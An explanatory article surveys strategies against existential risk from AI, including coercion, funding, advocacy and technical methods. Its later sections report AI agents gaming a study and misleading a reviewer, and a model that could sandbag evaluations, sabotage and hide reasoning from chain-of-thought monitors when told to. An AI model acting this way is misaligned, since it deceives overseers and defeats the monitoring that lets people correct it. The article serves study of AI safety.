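# Strategies for reducing existential risk from AI, including indirect and coercive options

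## What counts as a strategy against existential risk from AI?

Strategies for reducing existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) are courses of action people take or propose to lower the chance that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently deprives humanity of control over its future. Many are technical, such as research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. Others are political or commercial, such as campaigns for new laws, treaties between governments and conditions on investment. Some involve threats between states, sabotage or violence. Every strategy depends on the claim that changing some particular thing would make a catastrophe less likely, and most disputes about strategies are about that claim.

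An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Humanity could therefore survive an existential catastrophe but lose nearly everything it might have had. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) lists lasting disempowerment and the irrecoverable collapse of civilisation alongside threats to humanity's existence. A large AI-assisted cyberattack would be a disaster, but it would fall outside the definition unless it led to one of these outcomes.

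Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines it in nearly the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a measurable version in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). Under their definition, a system qualifies when it matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its cognitive skills, which they score from 0% to 100% using the kinds of tests psychologists give to people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions because human cognition is not really general either, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also matters in practice because a law that restricts AGI needs a test officials can use to tell when a system qualifies.

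Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at almost every intellectual task. Part of the worry is speed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes scenarios in which AI systems improve themselves and their abilities jump faster than people can understand or control. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, which can happen even when the system runs exactly as its programmers wrote it.

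### How AI could cause a catastrophe

The argument about loss of control has four steps. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that looks good to them, and it ends up with goals that differ from the ones they wanted. They then give it long tasks and the means to act in the world. The system has reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down, since both help with almost any goal. If it is capable enough, people notice too late or cannot reverse the process. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several published versions of this argument. Ajeya Cotra, writing in 2022, concentrates on the first step and argues that the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI probably leads to loss of control unless developers take specific countermeasures, while Joe Carlsmith concentrates on the pursuit of power. The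 argument depends on all four steps, so refuting any one would defeat it, and a strategy that prevented any one would be enough to avoid the outcome.

A second route to catastrophe is people using AI to gain lasting control over others. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of speakers on both sides of the debate about AI risk, found seven who argued that powerful AI becomes concentrated in a few organisations or states, that these use it for surveillance and subjugation, and that their control over whole populations may become permanent. Here the AI does what its owners want. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, and that anyone who fears this outcome must also explain how influence turns harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. One possible explanation is that past rulers needed soldiers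 and officials, who could refuse orders, and AI might replace them.

The third route is misuse, in which a person or group deliberately uses AI to do enormous harm, for instance by designing a pathogen. Eight speakers in the same study held that civilisational danger comes from human misuse and that AI is a tool with no agency of its own to fear. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds systemic risks, which arise from the way many AI systems interact with economies and institutions, even if no individual system behaves badly. Other overviews divide the field differently, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) calls the divisions fairly subjective.

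The routes also interact. For example, an attacker who corrupts a training process can produce a misaligned system. Choosing a strategy is harder because a measure against one route can increase the risk from another. Restricting powerful AI to a few well-guarded groups makes misuse harder but a seizure of power easier, and spreading it widely has roughly the opposite effect.

### Who builds the most capable AI, and what they need

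A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI models. The main ones in the United States are the companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Chinese companies, including Alibaba, also work on general AI. All of these organisations depend on others for compute, the chips and processing time used to train and run AI models. The chips come from a long supply chain with few suppliers. According to the literature review *Advanced AI Governance*, Carl Zeiss in Germany supplies lenses to ASML in the Netherlands, ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan produce the chips. Cloud companies then rent out computing time. Several governments could therefore interrupt the supply.

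Developers also need large amounts of electricity, along with sites and grid connections. They need investors, because they must pay for training long before it brings in revenue, and they need researchers with scarce skills. Finally, they need legal permission, which they have by default in most places because no law forbids what they do. Each of these needs is a possible point of intervention, meaning any event, group or condition on the path to catastrophe that someone could change. Anyone who controls something a developer needs or fears losing has leverage over that developer.

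### Direct and indirect strategies

Strategies can be direct or indirect. A direct strategy changes AI systems themselves or comes from those with authority over how developers build them, such as a company's engineers and board or a government that regulates the company. An indirect strategy changes something that affects developers' choices or society's vulnerability. *Advanced AI Governance* makes a related distinction between actors whose decisions directly shape AI and actors who matter because they strongly affect others' decisions.

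Whether a strategy is direct does not depend on how much force it uses. A foreign air strike on a data centre is indirect, because it works by removing compute and the foreign power has no authority over the developer's designs. Writing a safer training procedure is direct, though it involves no force. An actor's position can also change. A campaigner who lobbies for a licensing law acts indirectly, while the regulator who later applies it acts directly.

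The other difference is whether a strategy influences people by persuasion, exchange or coercion. Purely technical work by a developer's own staff may not need to influence anyone, but if someone else must adopt the result or pay for it, the strategy involves one of the three. Persuasion gives people reasons or evidence without changing their options. Exchange adds an option, such as money or a contract in return for a change of conduct. Coercion is harder to define.

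### What coercion is

Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Force can work on the body alone, as when a guard locks someone in a cell. A threat leaves the decision to the victim but makes one of the options terrible, as when a robber demands the victim's money or life.

Modern discussion starts from a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick, which dealt with threats and left force aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified form of his analysis. One party, P, coerces another, Q, into not doing some act A when:

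1. P aims to keep Q from doing A;
2. P communicates a claim to Q;
3. the claim indicates that, if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes A less desirable to Q than refraining;
4. Q finds the claim credible;
5. Q does not do A;
6. part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

The third condition needs care because offers have the same logical form as threats. A robber and a travel agent both propose to do one thing if the other person pays and another if not. The difference lies in the baseline, the situation against which one measures the proposal. A passer-by who refuses the robber ends up worse off than normal, while a customer who refuses the travel agent is simply left without a holiday, as before.

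Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on what counts as normal. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day promises to skip the beating if the slave performs a task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, and the slave would prefer the moral one, so the proposal is a threat.

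The same difficulty arises in business. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, reports Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. A chip supplier resembles the merchant if it declines to renew an AI company's contract unless the company accepts safety conditions. If it threatens to break a contract already in force, it is much closer to the robber. Joan McGregor, whose account the Stanford entry also covers, looks at bargaining power instead of baselines. On her view, a stronger party coerces a weaker one when the weaker one depends on it, and it can influence whether the weaker one suffers a serious evil and takes advantage of this. A sole supplier might then coerce without breaking any promise, if the ruin of a business counts as a serious enough evil.

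Philosophers also disagree about whether coercion must be wrongful. On moralised accounts, only illegitimate proposals coerce, while on non-moralised accounts a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces just as the robber does. The non-moralised view is more useful for AI strategy because it counts both a statute with heavy penalties and a saboteur's threat as coercion, and leaves open whether either is justified. It also helps to set aside Nozick's requirement that the threat succeed, as Grant Lamond does, since people have to judge a strategy before they know whether it will work. Coercion is therefore getting someone to act or stop by force or by a threat to make them worse off, and a coercive strategy is one that attempts this. Disapproval alone does not qualify, although John Stuart Mill wrote of the "moral coercion of public opinion".

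Lawful state coercion and private force both fit this definition but differ in legitimacy. Thomas Aquinas reserved the power to coerce for the whole people or a public authority, with a lesser power for heads of households. Thomas Hobbes argued that whoever keeps an agreement first has no assurance that the other side will follow, unless some power can compel it. An AI developer willing to slow down if its rivals did the same is in that position. Threats can even increase freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of laws against theft, which remove one option but make secure property possible. Anderson (2011) argues that the authority of states depends on a monopoly on the right to coerce. If he is correct, private force does harm beyond the immediate damage. The state's right to coerce also has limits. John Locke thought that people may resist an official who exceeds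 his legal powers as they would resist a thief. Threats between governments fit neither category well, because governments have no common authority above them.

### One decision, three kinds of pressure

Suppose a frontier developer is deciding whether to start a training run much larger than any before it, and several people want the developer to wait.

A member of an AI company's safety team uses direct persuasion when they show the chief executive test results in which the previous model concealed its errors. Outside scientists use indirect persuasion when they publish similar evidence and the company's employees begin asking questions. An investor uses exchange by offering better terms on the next round of funding if the company first submits to an outside review. A regulator uses coercion when it announces that it will fine the company and close the site if the training run begins without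 a licence. A rival state that threatens to disable the data centre and a private group that damages it also use coercion, but without the regulator's legal authority.

Persuasion, exchange and threats can usually be distinguished by what happens to the company if it refuses. If it resists persuasion, it keeps everything it had. If it declines an exchange, it forgoes a benefit. If it defies a threat, it stands to lose something it already had, or something the law would otherwise have let it do. Each approach also has a different weakness. A convinced executive can change her mind when a competitor pulls ahead, a company offered an exchange may find another investor who asks for less, and a company under threat may hide the training run or move it abroad.

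### Two existing lists

A post on an online forum offers a convenient inventory of ways to influence frontier AI companies. Its author names fifteen levers, says that the list took one day of thought, and does not analyse how effective they are. Sorted by the two distinctions above, they look like this:

| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| **Persuasion** | Join them | Convince them; spread memes to them; set social expectations; set standards |
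| **Exchange** | Build something for them; collaborate with them | Invest in them; sell to them; buy from them; shape their market; change their talent pipeline; insure them |
| **Coercion** | Regulate them | Sue them |

Some placements are debatable. Standards begin as persuasion and become coercive once they become law, and an investor who gains board seats acquires direct authority. Even so, eleven of the fifteen levers are indirect, and the only two coercive ones work through the state. The list includes neither threats between countries nor private force. The author deliberately leaves out efforts to make society more resilient and intermediate steps such as shaping public opinion, and assumes that companies will remain the leading developers.

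*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracts 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks that governments, standards bodies and researchers published between 2023 and 2025, and sorts them into four categories with 23 subcategories. It defines a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. Processes for operating AI, such as testing and monitoring, account for 295 entries, governance and oversight for 248, transparency and accountability for 171, and technical and security measures for 101. Only nine entries concern model alignment, the attempt to make systems adhere to human values and intentions. That count reflects how often the chosen documents list such measures and is weak evidence of their importance. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) has since extended the taxonomy with measures from AI incidents.

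The two lists barely overlap because most of the 831 entries describe what an organisation that develops or deploys AI should do, while the fifteen levers describe how someone else might get it to do so. A full strategy needs both. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their documents pay less attention to regulators, purchasers, users and affected communities, and they, too, did not evaluate effectiveness or cost. Sixteen of their mitigations, including giving testimony to policymakers, fitted none of the categories.

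## Do existing organisations work on too few strategies?

Organisations trying to reduce existential risk from AI have several times as much money as they had two years ago. Most of the grants that outsiders can trace go to technical research and to training people to do it.

The largest funder by far is the philanthropy Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Fieldbuilding means recruiting and training people and helping new organisations start. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. These totals exclude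 its AI policy work, so they don't show how it divides its money between research and politics.

A digest of AI safety funders that appeared online in 2026 gives these rough figures for the five largest:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
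| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

The compiler used public information and guessed where there was none, for instance by doubling Longview's figure for the first half of 2026 to estimate the full year. The compiler also warns that some money may appear in two rows. On these numbers, Coefficient Giving's share of the five funders' total falls from about three quarters to 58%, which is still enough for its preferences to shape the field. Jaan Tallinn, who backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has different preferences. He wants to support liability laws, certification of data centres and off-switches, but he has about a thirtieth as much to give as Coefficient Giving.

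Much larger sums may follow. Fortune reported in March 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, had pledged $1 billion in grants over the next year for all its charitable work. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the company's IPO price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many Anthropic employees must wait until the following spring to sell or donate most of their shares. Nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety.

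Anthropic is putting 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* reports that the fund will not use them for lobbying or political giving. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, says in the same article that charities tend to reshape their programmes to suit the available money. If she is right, wealth from AI companies could widen the gap between research and political work even if no donor intends it.

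### Who does the work

Headcounts are older and rougher than the funding figures. A September 2025 count found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Most of the non-technical group are governance researchers or staff at government bodies such as the European AI Office. Organisations labelled as advocacy groups in the count have 79 staff, about 7% of the total.

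Readers of the count found both omissions and overcounting. It missed many academics and Chinese institutes, and it counted 25 people at one British institute when perhaps a quarter of them work on the relevant risks. The technical table also lists one organisation twice. A spring 2026 review of hiring needs still listed a reliable headcount as something the field lacks.

The only estimate of how many people focus on safety at the AI companies themselves is a guess. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) suggested that they might fit on one transatlantic flight.

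Michael Dickens's 2025 review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities comes closest to mapping the field. According to its summary, the review covers 34 areas and identifies 77 organisations, and work on implementing safety measures gets less than 10% as much funding as research. Implementation here means work such as drafting legal clauses, briefing officials and explaining the risk to the public.

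The 10% figure is weaker than it looks. Rethink Priorities prepared the summary, but in the body of the review Dickens says he made no serious attempt to compare spending on research with spending on policy and advocacy, although his impression is that research gets much more. He had three months and no background in policy, and he spent an hour on some topics that could have filled a doctoral dissertation. Rethink Priorities had asked for a broad survey of neglected options, but Dickens studied two areas in detail, advocacy about existential risk and ways of making advanced AI go well for animals. He set technical research aside at the start because it was better funded and other people knew it better. The review therefore gives reasons to fund more advocacy, but it cannot show that any particular kind of technical research is overfunded.

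Staff numbers support the same conclusion. Dickens cites an estimate by Jason Green-Lowe, who used LinkedIn data and found about three AI governance researchers for every advocate. The underlying count, which covers the United States, is 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 to one. Green-Lowe was not a neutral observer, because he ran an advocacy group that most of the field's institutional funders had turned down. His method was also rough, since he sorted people by job title and a quick look at their biographies. But when he credited every researcher with some part-time advocacy, the ratio stayed close to three to one.

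The ratio of researchers to advocates does not by itself show a problem. The argument for changing it is that most policy research helps only if someone takes the results to decision-makers. A good analysis of licensing rules is more useful to fifty advocates than to five, so the value of another researcher depends on how many advocates there are. Dickens thinks researchers would ideally spend 10 to 20 years working towards a consensus on how to govern AI before advocates promoted it, but that transformative AI, meaning AI capable of radically changing society, may well arrive first. Of his four top recommendations, two concern animals and two follow from this reasoning: talking to policymakers about existential risk and writing bills they can sponsor.

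He also lists who was working on each project he considered. Some of the lists are very short:

| Project | Organisations Dickens found |
|---|---|
| Explaining the risk in books, videos and articles | 9, plus individuals |
| Talking to policymakers about extinction risk | 7, some with one full-time person or less on the task |
| Monitoring companies' safety practices | 4 |
| Writing legislation | 3, one of them mostly defunct |
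| Running public campaigns aimed at AI companies | 2 |
| Pressing governments directly for a treaty | 1 |
| Organising a pledge by scientists not to build advanced AI | none active |
| Holding systematic talks with company executives | none |
| Interesting international peace organisations in AI | none |

The lists are incomplete. For example, Dickens names one group that supports whistleblowers, while the 2025 headcount includes another. The lists may also miss people who draft bills or talk to executives, since they may have good reasons to do it quietly. None of his project ideas involves investors or insurers, although both appear among the fifteen ways of influencing companies in the inventory described earlier. Even so, *AI safety advocacy*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, supports his general conclusion and also describes advocacy as often neglected compared with research.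 This confirmation is only partly independent, because Dickens and 80,000 Hours belong to the same small community and read the same material.

### The argument for every point of intervention

An essay published online in December 2025 goes further than Dickens. Its author believes that AGI will kill everyone by default and argues that people trying to prevent this should attend to every plausible point of intervention rather than concentrate on the few that look best.

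The author argues that several events must all happen before AGI can kill everyone, and that each can usually happen in more than one way. For instance, several funders might support a given research group, and several groups might make the same discovery. It is often easy to block some of these ways and hard to block the rest, so people block the easy ones and stop because the event remains likely. The author responds that small reductions in likelihood at many points add up. Different kinds of effort are also less likely to fail together. An international ban on AGI research might fail while a strong norm against it among academics succeeds, and the author thinks either could slow the research substantially.

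One of the essay's examples is a person who was trying to interest the French government in existential risk from AI. People in policy tend to think that only the United States and China matter. The author considered the effort valuable partly because almost nobody else was making it. However, the author did not know whether it was likely to work and acknowledged that it might encourage France to invest in AI research.

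The essay also explains how a field of sensible people could overlook good options. Every organisation has to specialise. The people who join one tend to think already that its work is especially important, and they have an incentive to keep thinking so. When they decide how to use their own time, they rightly discard all but the best one or two options, but then they talk about strategy in general as if the rest were worthless. People also find it easier to cooperate on work that others already fund and respect.

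This can leave nobody working on a widely admired option. Suppose three groups rank technical research, lobbying and public education first, respectively, and all rank treaty work second. Each might agree that a treaty matters nearly as much as its own project, yet none works on one. The essay gives no evidence of how often this happens. But Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, says that there are "critical, basic problems that no one owns", which is what we would expect if the essay were right.

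The author does not recommend trying everything, since most plans do not help and many do harm, and rules out actions that almost anyone would condemn after a few minutes' thought. The author also accepts that working at many points costs more and can leave the most important ones short of people. Still, the essay's list of neglected points ranges from treaties and the opinions of students and journalists to brain preservation. The theory behind the last is that people might accept fewer technological risks if they expected an end to involuntary death. The link to AI is so indirect that nobody working on brain preservation could tell whether they were making AI any safer.

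### Does the arithmetic favour spreading effort?

The essay gives an example in which a disaster requires five events, each with a probability of 0.9. If the events are independent, the probability of disaster is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The example is useful for comparing ways of dividing effort, but it is not an estimate of the risk from AI, and the essay warns against estimating a disaster's probability by breaking it into steps and multiplying their probabilities. The comparisons below are hypothetical and do not come from the essay.

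Suppose that those trying to prevent the disaster can take a total of 0.4 off the five probabilities. They can take it all from one event or divide it equally:

| Action | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 0.59 |
| Cut one event from 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Cut all five events from 0.9 to 0.82 | 0.37 |

Concentrating effort on one event lowers the total most. Dividing it equally is the worst option, because numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are all equal. Once one event's probability has fallen to 0.5, lowering it by another 0.01 reduces the total by about 0.0066, while lowering any of the others by 0.01 reduces it by only 0.0036. Anyone who can keep lowering one event's probability with the same effort for each reduction should work only on that event.

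Further work on the same event usually achieves less than the first work did, because the easiest progress comes first. Suppose a disaster happens only if five independent events all occur, each with probability 0.9, and there are five units of effort to spend. The first unit spent on any event cuts its probability by 0.12, and each further unit on that event achieves half as much as the one before. Spending all five units on one event reduces the probability of disaster to 0.44, while spending one on each event reduces it to 0.29. With these numbers, spreading the effort works better as long as each further unit achieves less than about 87% of what the previous one did. The case for working on many events therefore depends mainly on diminishing returns.

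Dickens relies on the same idea when he compares work on AI safety with work on AI and animals. He suggests that cost-effectiveness may be inversely proportional to the amount already invested. If research and implementation were equally important and equally likely to succeed, but research had ten times the money, this would imply that the next dollar would do ten times as much good if spent on implementation. Even if implementation were only a fifth as promising, the next dollar would still do more good there. But this is a rule of thumb, and nobody has measured the returns on either kind of work.

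Returns do not always diminish. Suppose that one of the five events is that somebody builds a dangerous system, and that five developers each have an independent 37% chance of doing so. The event then has a probability of 0.9. Stopping one developer lowers this only to 0.84, because the other four carry on. Stopping a second lowers it to 0.75, a third to 0.60, a fourth to 0.37 and the fifth to zero. Each success lowers the probability by more than the last, so a campaign that stops one company and then moves on to something else has wasted much of its effort. The essay's argument holds only if the remaining developers become harder to stop faster than the benefit of stopping them grows. A law or treaty that binds all five at once avoids this problem, which is a reason to put a lot of effort into law if there is a realistic chance of getting it.

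When it is unclear which event anyone can change, it makes sense to start by working on several, provided that people can check what works and redirect their effort. Suppose that only one of the five events will respond to effort, that nobody knows which, and that returns do not diminish. Putting all the effort into one event chosen at random gives a one-in-five chance of cutting the risk to 0.33 and otherwise leaves it at 0.59, for an average of 0.54. Dividing the effort equally gives 0.54 for certain, so spreading alone does no better on average. But if people first spread half the effort equally, see which event responds and put the other half there, the risk falls to 0.43.

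So far the events have been independent, but real ones often share causes. Suppose that half the time a common cause makes all five events certain, and that otherwise each has an independent probability of 0.8. Each event still has an overall probability of 0.9, but the probability of disaster rises from 0.59 to 0.66. The common cause accounts for 0.5 of that, which work on separate events cannot reduce. Lowering the chance of the common cause from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the total to 0.60. Achieving the same reduction by working on the events separately would require lowering all five from 0.8 to 0.72. The essay argues, without numbers, that if governments and researchers both refuse to stop, one funder may be paying both, or the danger may not feel real to either, and it may be better to work on that shared cause than on governments and researchers separately. Competition between AI companies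 is another obvious candidate for a common cause, since it affects how cautiously they test, how soon they release and how hard they resist regulation.

A single chain of events is also too simple a model of AI risk, because blocking one of the three routes to catastrophe can leave the other two open. Some breadth is therefore necessary whatever the returns on each strategy. Measures that affect all three routes, such as limits on training the most capable models, deserve more effort than we would give them by counting the links in any one chain.

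### Reasons to leave a strategy alone

Pursuing more strategies would spread experienced people more thinly, and the field is already short of them. The spring 2026 review of hiring needs found that organisations struggle to fill senior research and operations posts, and estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants for AI safety. Coefficient Giving says that limited staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. If a dozen new organisations were founded, some of their directors would come from groups that already do good work.

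At junior level, by contrast, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Together they should produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than the field's senior researchers can supervise. Comparable programmes for governance and policy produce a few hundred. Some of the rejected research applicants could do other work, and many strategies need lawyers, organisers or insurance specialists who would never have become alignment researchers. The shortage of senior people is a serious objection to founding many groups at once, but a much weaker one to recruiting outsiders or expanding small groups.

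New groups are often weak. One of the three organisations that Dickens found writing AI legislation had mostly stopped operating by the time he listed it. Full-time advocates also have an advantage over occasional ones, because meeting legislators every week teaches them which explanations work. A bad meeting may make it harder for the next group to get a meeting. The essay advises directing competent newcomers towards starting something neglected, but if many of them did this alone, they would create a crowd of one-person projects. It would usually make more sense for them to join an existing small group.

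Funders can strengthen new groups by giving them enough money to hire well. Coefficient Giving has shown that it will do this, but its largest commitment went to alignment research, which already had more people than most alternatives. Project Tailwind is meant to find founders for a wider range of work, using scouts and a bounty for successful referrals, but it is too new to judge.

There are also good reasons for organisations to specialise. A laboratory with years of experience testing AI models should probably not take up lobbying, and the essay agrees that an organisation is right to narrow its own options to a few. The argument for breadth applies to funders and people choosing a career, whose money or time is not yet committed. But funders have constraints too. The hiring review says that Coefficient Giving avoids whole groups of projects because of limits on how it can position itself.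 When one organisation supplies more than half the money, whatever it cannot support is likely to stay small, even if many people in the field think it worthwhile. The most likely remedy is more funders with different constraints, so it matters a good deal whether the new donors from Anthropic and OpenAI are constrained differently.

People may also neglect an option because they considered it and decided it was bad. Dickens thinks much past advocacy about AI risk backfired because hearing that AI would be enormously important persuaded some people to try to build it first. He believes advocates can avoid this by stressing that AI is dangerous whoever builds it, but others whose judgement he respects think advocacy backfires by default, and he says he does not understand why. A general call to try neglected options can also lead to the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful act needs only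 one willing person and someone does it even though everyone else who considered it declined.

Nobody may be working on a strategy because many people have rejected it, or because nobody has examined it. Asking the people who would have had to reject it usually shows which. If they can explain what would go wrong, and the explanation covers every version of the idea, newcomers should leave it alone. Violence against AI researchers is one such idea. Talking to peace organisations about AI does not seem to be, since Dickens found nobody who had tried it, and his only specific worry was that he did not know which organisations to approach or what evidence would persuade them. One person could probably find out in a few months.

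## How far can technical research and company commitments go?

Technical research receives most of the field's money, but a result lowers the risk only if the method works, it keeps working on more capable models, and developers use it even when a competitor could save time and money by skipping it. Companies make safety commitments partly to assure everyone else that they will use such methods.

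Alignment training changes a model's behavior by rewarding what its developers want or by giving it examples to imitate. If it works, it removes misalignment at the source. But trainers can reward only what they can observe, so they may end up with a model that behaves well only when someone might be checking. This problem gets worse as models produce more work that people cannot judge. It is easier to get developers to adopt alignment training than most other safety measures because customers also want a model that does what they ask, although they may care less about how it behaves when nobody is looking.

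Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing by examining the numbers inside it. A reliable method could expose a deceptive plan that the model's words conceal. For this to reduce risk, researchers would have to identify the right internal signals and find them again in each new model, and a developer would have to be willing to delay a product when those signals showed a problem. A simple version is already in use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to a more thorough check.

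Evaluations measure what a model can do and tends to do, usually before release. Some test whether it could help someone make a weapon, and others check whether it cheats when given the chance. Because an evaluation does not itself make the model safer, it helps only if the result is clear enough to act on, a stronger model cannot deliberately underperform, and the developer will hold back a model that fails.

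Monitoring means checking what a model does as it works, so that people can stop it before it does harm. The monitors are mostly other AI models, which read the model's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. This works only if harmful plans show up somewhere the monitor can see and stronger models don't become good at hiding them. Monitoring also requires extra computing, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models.

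### Can alignment training fix known failures?

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do one part of alignment research on their own. The August 2026 study came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and the agents ran on the company's model Claude Opus 4.8. The authors chose ten failures that existing tests can measure:

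- sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's mistakes
- jailbreaks, in which a model complies with a disguised harmful request
- prompt injection, in which it obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking, or scoring well on a measure without doing what the user wanted
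- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small, openly available model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitor then checked the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate evaluator scored the result. The agents could build on one another's results, but the rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model.

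The score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the training covered:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 had closed half the gap to 1.0. The score for each failure was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five tests, so it fell to zero if any one test showed no improvement.

According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They nearly always did better in audits where another AI model generated conversations to provoke bad behaviour.

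The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise a method for one failure and covered seven of the failures between them. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. The comparison favored the agents, because their figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing how they performed. The best human idea on deception was also much better than the average, and Anthropic describes the agents' best method as only 20% better than that idea. Chen and colleagues sensibly treat the result as evidence that agents can search through many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

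There are signs that these methods make models less capable. The paper excluded any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but its check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores on a test of following precise instructions fell for all ten reported methods, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. If a loss of that size is real, a developer that has to sell its model would notice it.

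A monitor also confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same method hoping for a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. The monitor could catch them partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing, and Anthropic warns that future models might not.

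In a further experiment, the agent Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, the agent found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that each generation of AI can help align the next. But the agent was optimising its score on the same kind of audit that produced these figures, and the two models were close in general capability, scoring 156 and 158 on the index used in the paper.

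The main limitation is the choice of failures. A computer can score the tests for all ten, and the authors say their results may not carry over to research that people find hard to judge. The argument about loss of control is mostly about such hard-to-judge cases. For instance, no existing test is sure to catch a system that understands its situation and behaves well until it no longer has to.

### Do the methods keep working on stronger models?

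The best recent evidence on monitoring is discouraging. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on most measures. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But Astra is also better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

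OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to hide. The company has found no sign of Astra concealing reasoning in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that evasion may work mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. So the evidence shows that the model can evade monitoring when told to, but not that it does so on its own.

Still, good test results are less informative when a model can hide its goals. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that tests catch such a model 90% of the time and never flag a harmless one. A clean result then lowers the chance to about 1%. If the model can hide well enough that the tests catch it only half the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 5%. Astra's better behaviour therefore does not simply offset its reduced monitorability, which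 makes that behaviour weaker evidence of safety.

There had been some warning of the decline. Gizmodo notes that in 2025 several OpenAI researchers put their names to a paper calling chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". Astra also uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation before any text appears. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would copy this design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily blame it for making Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

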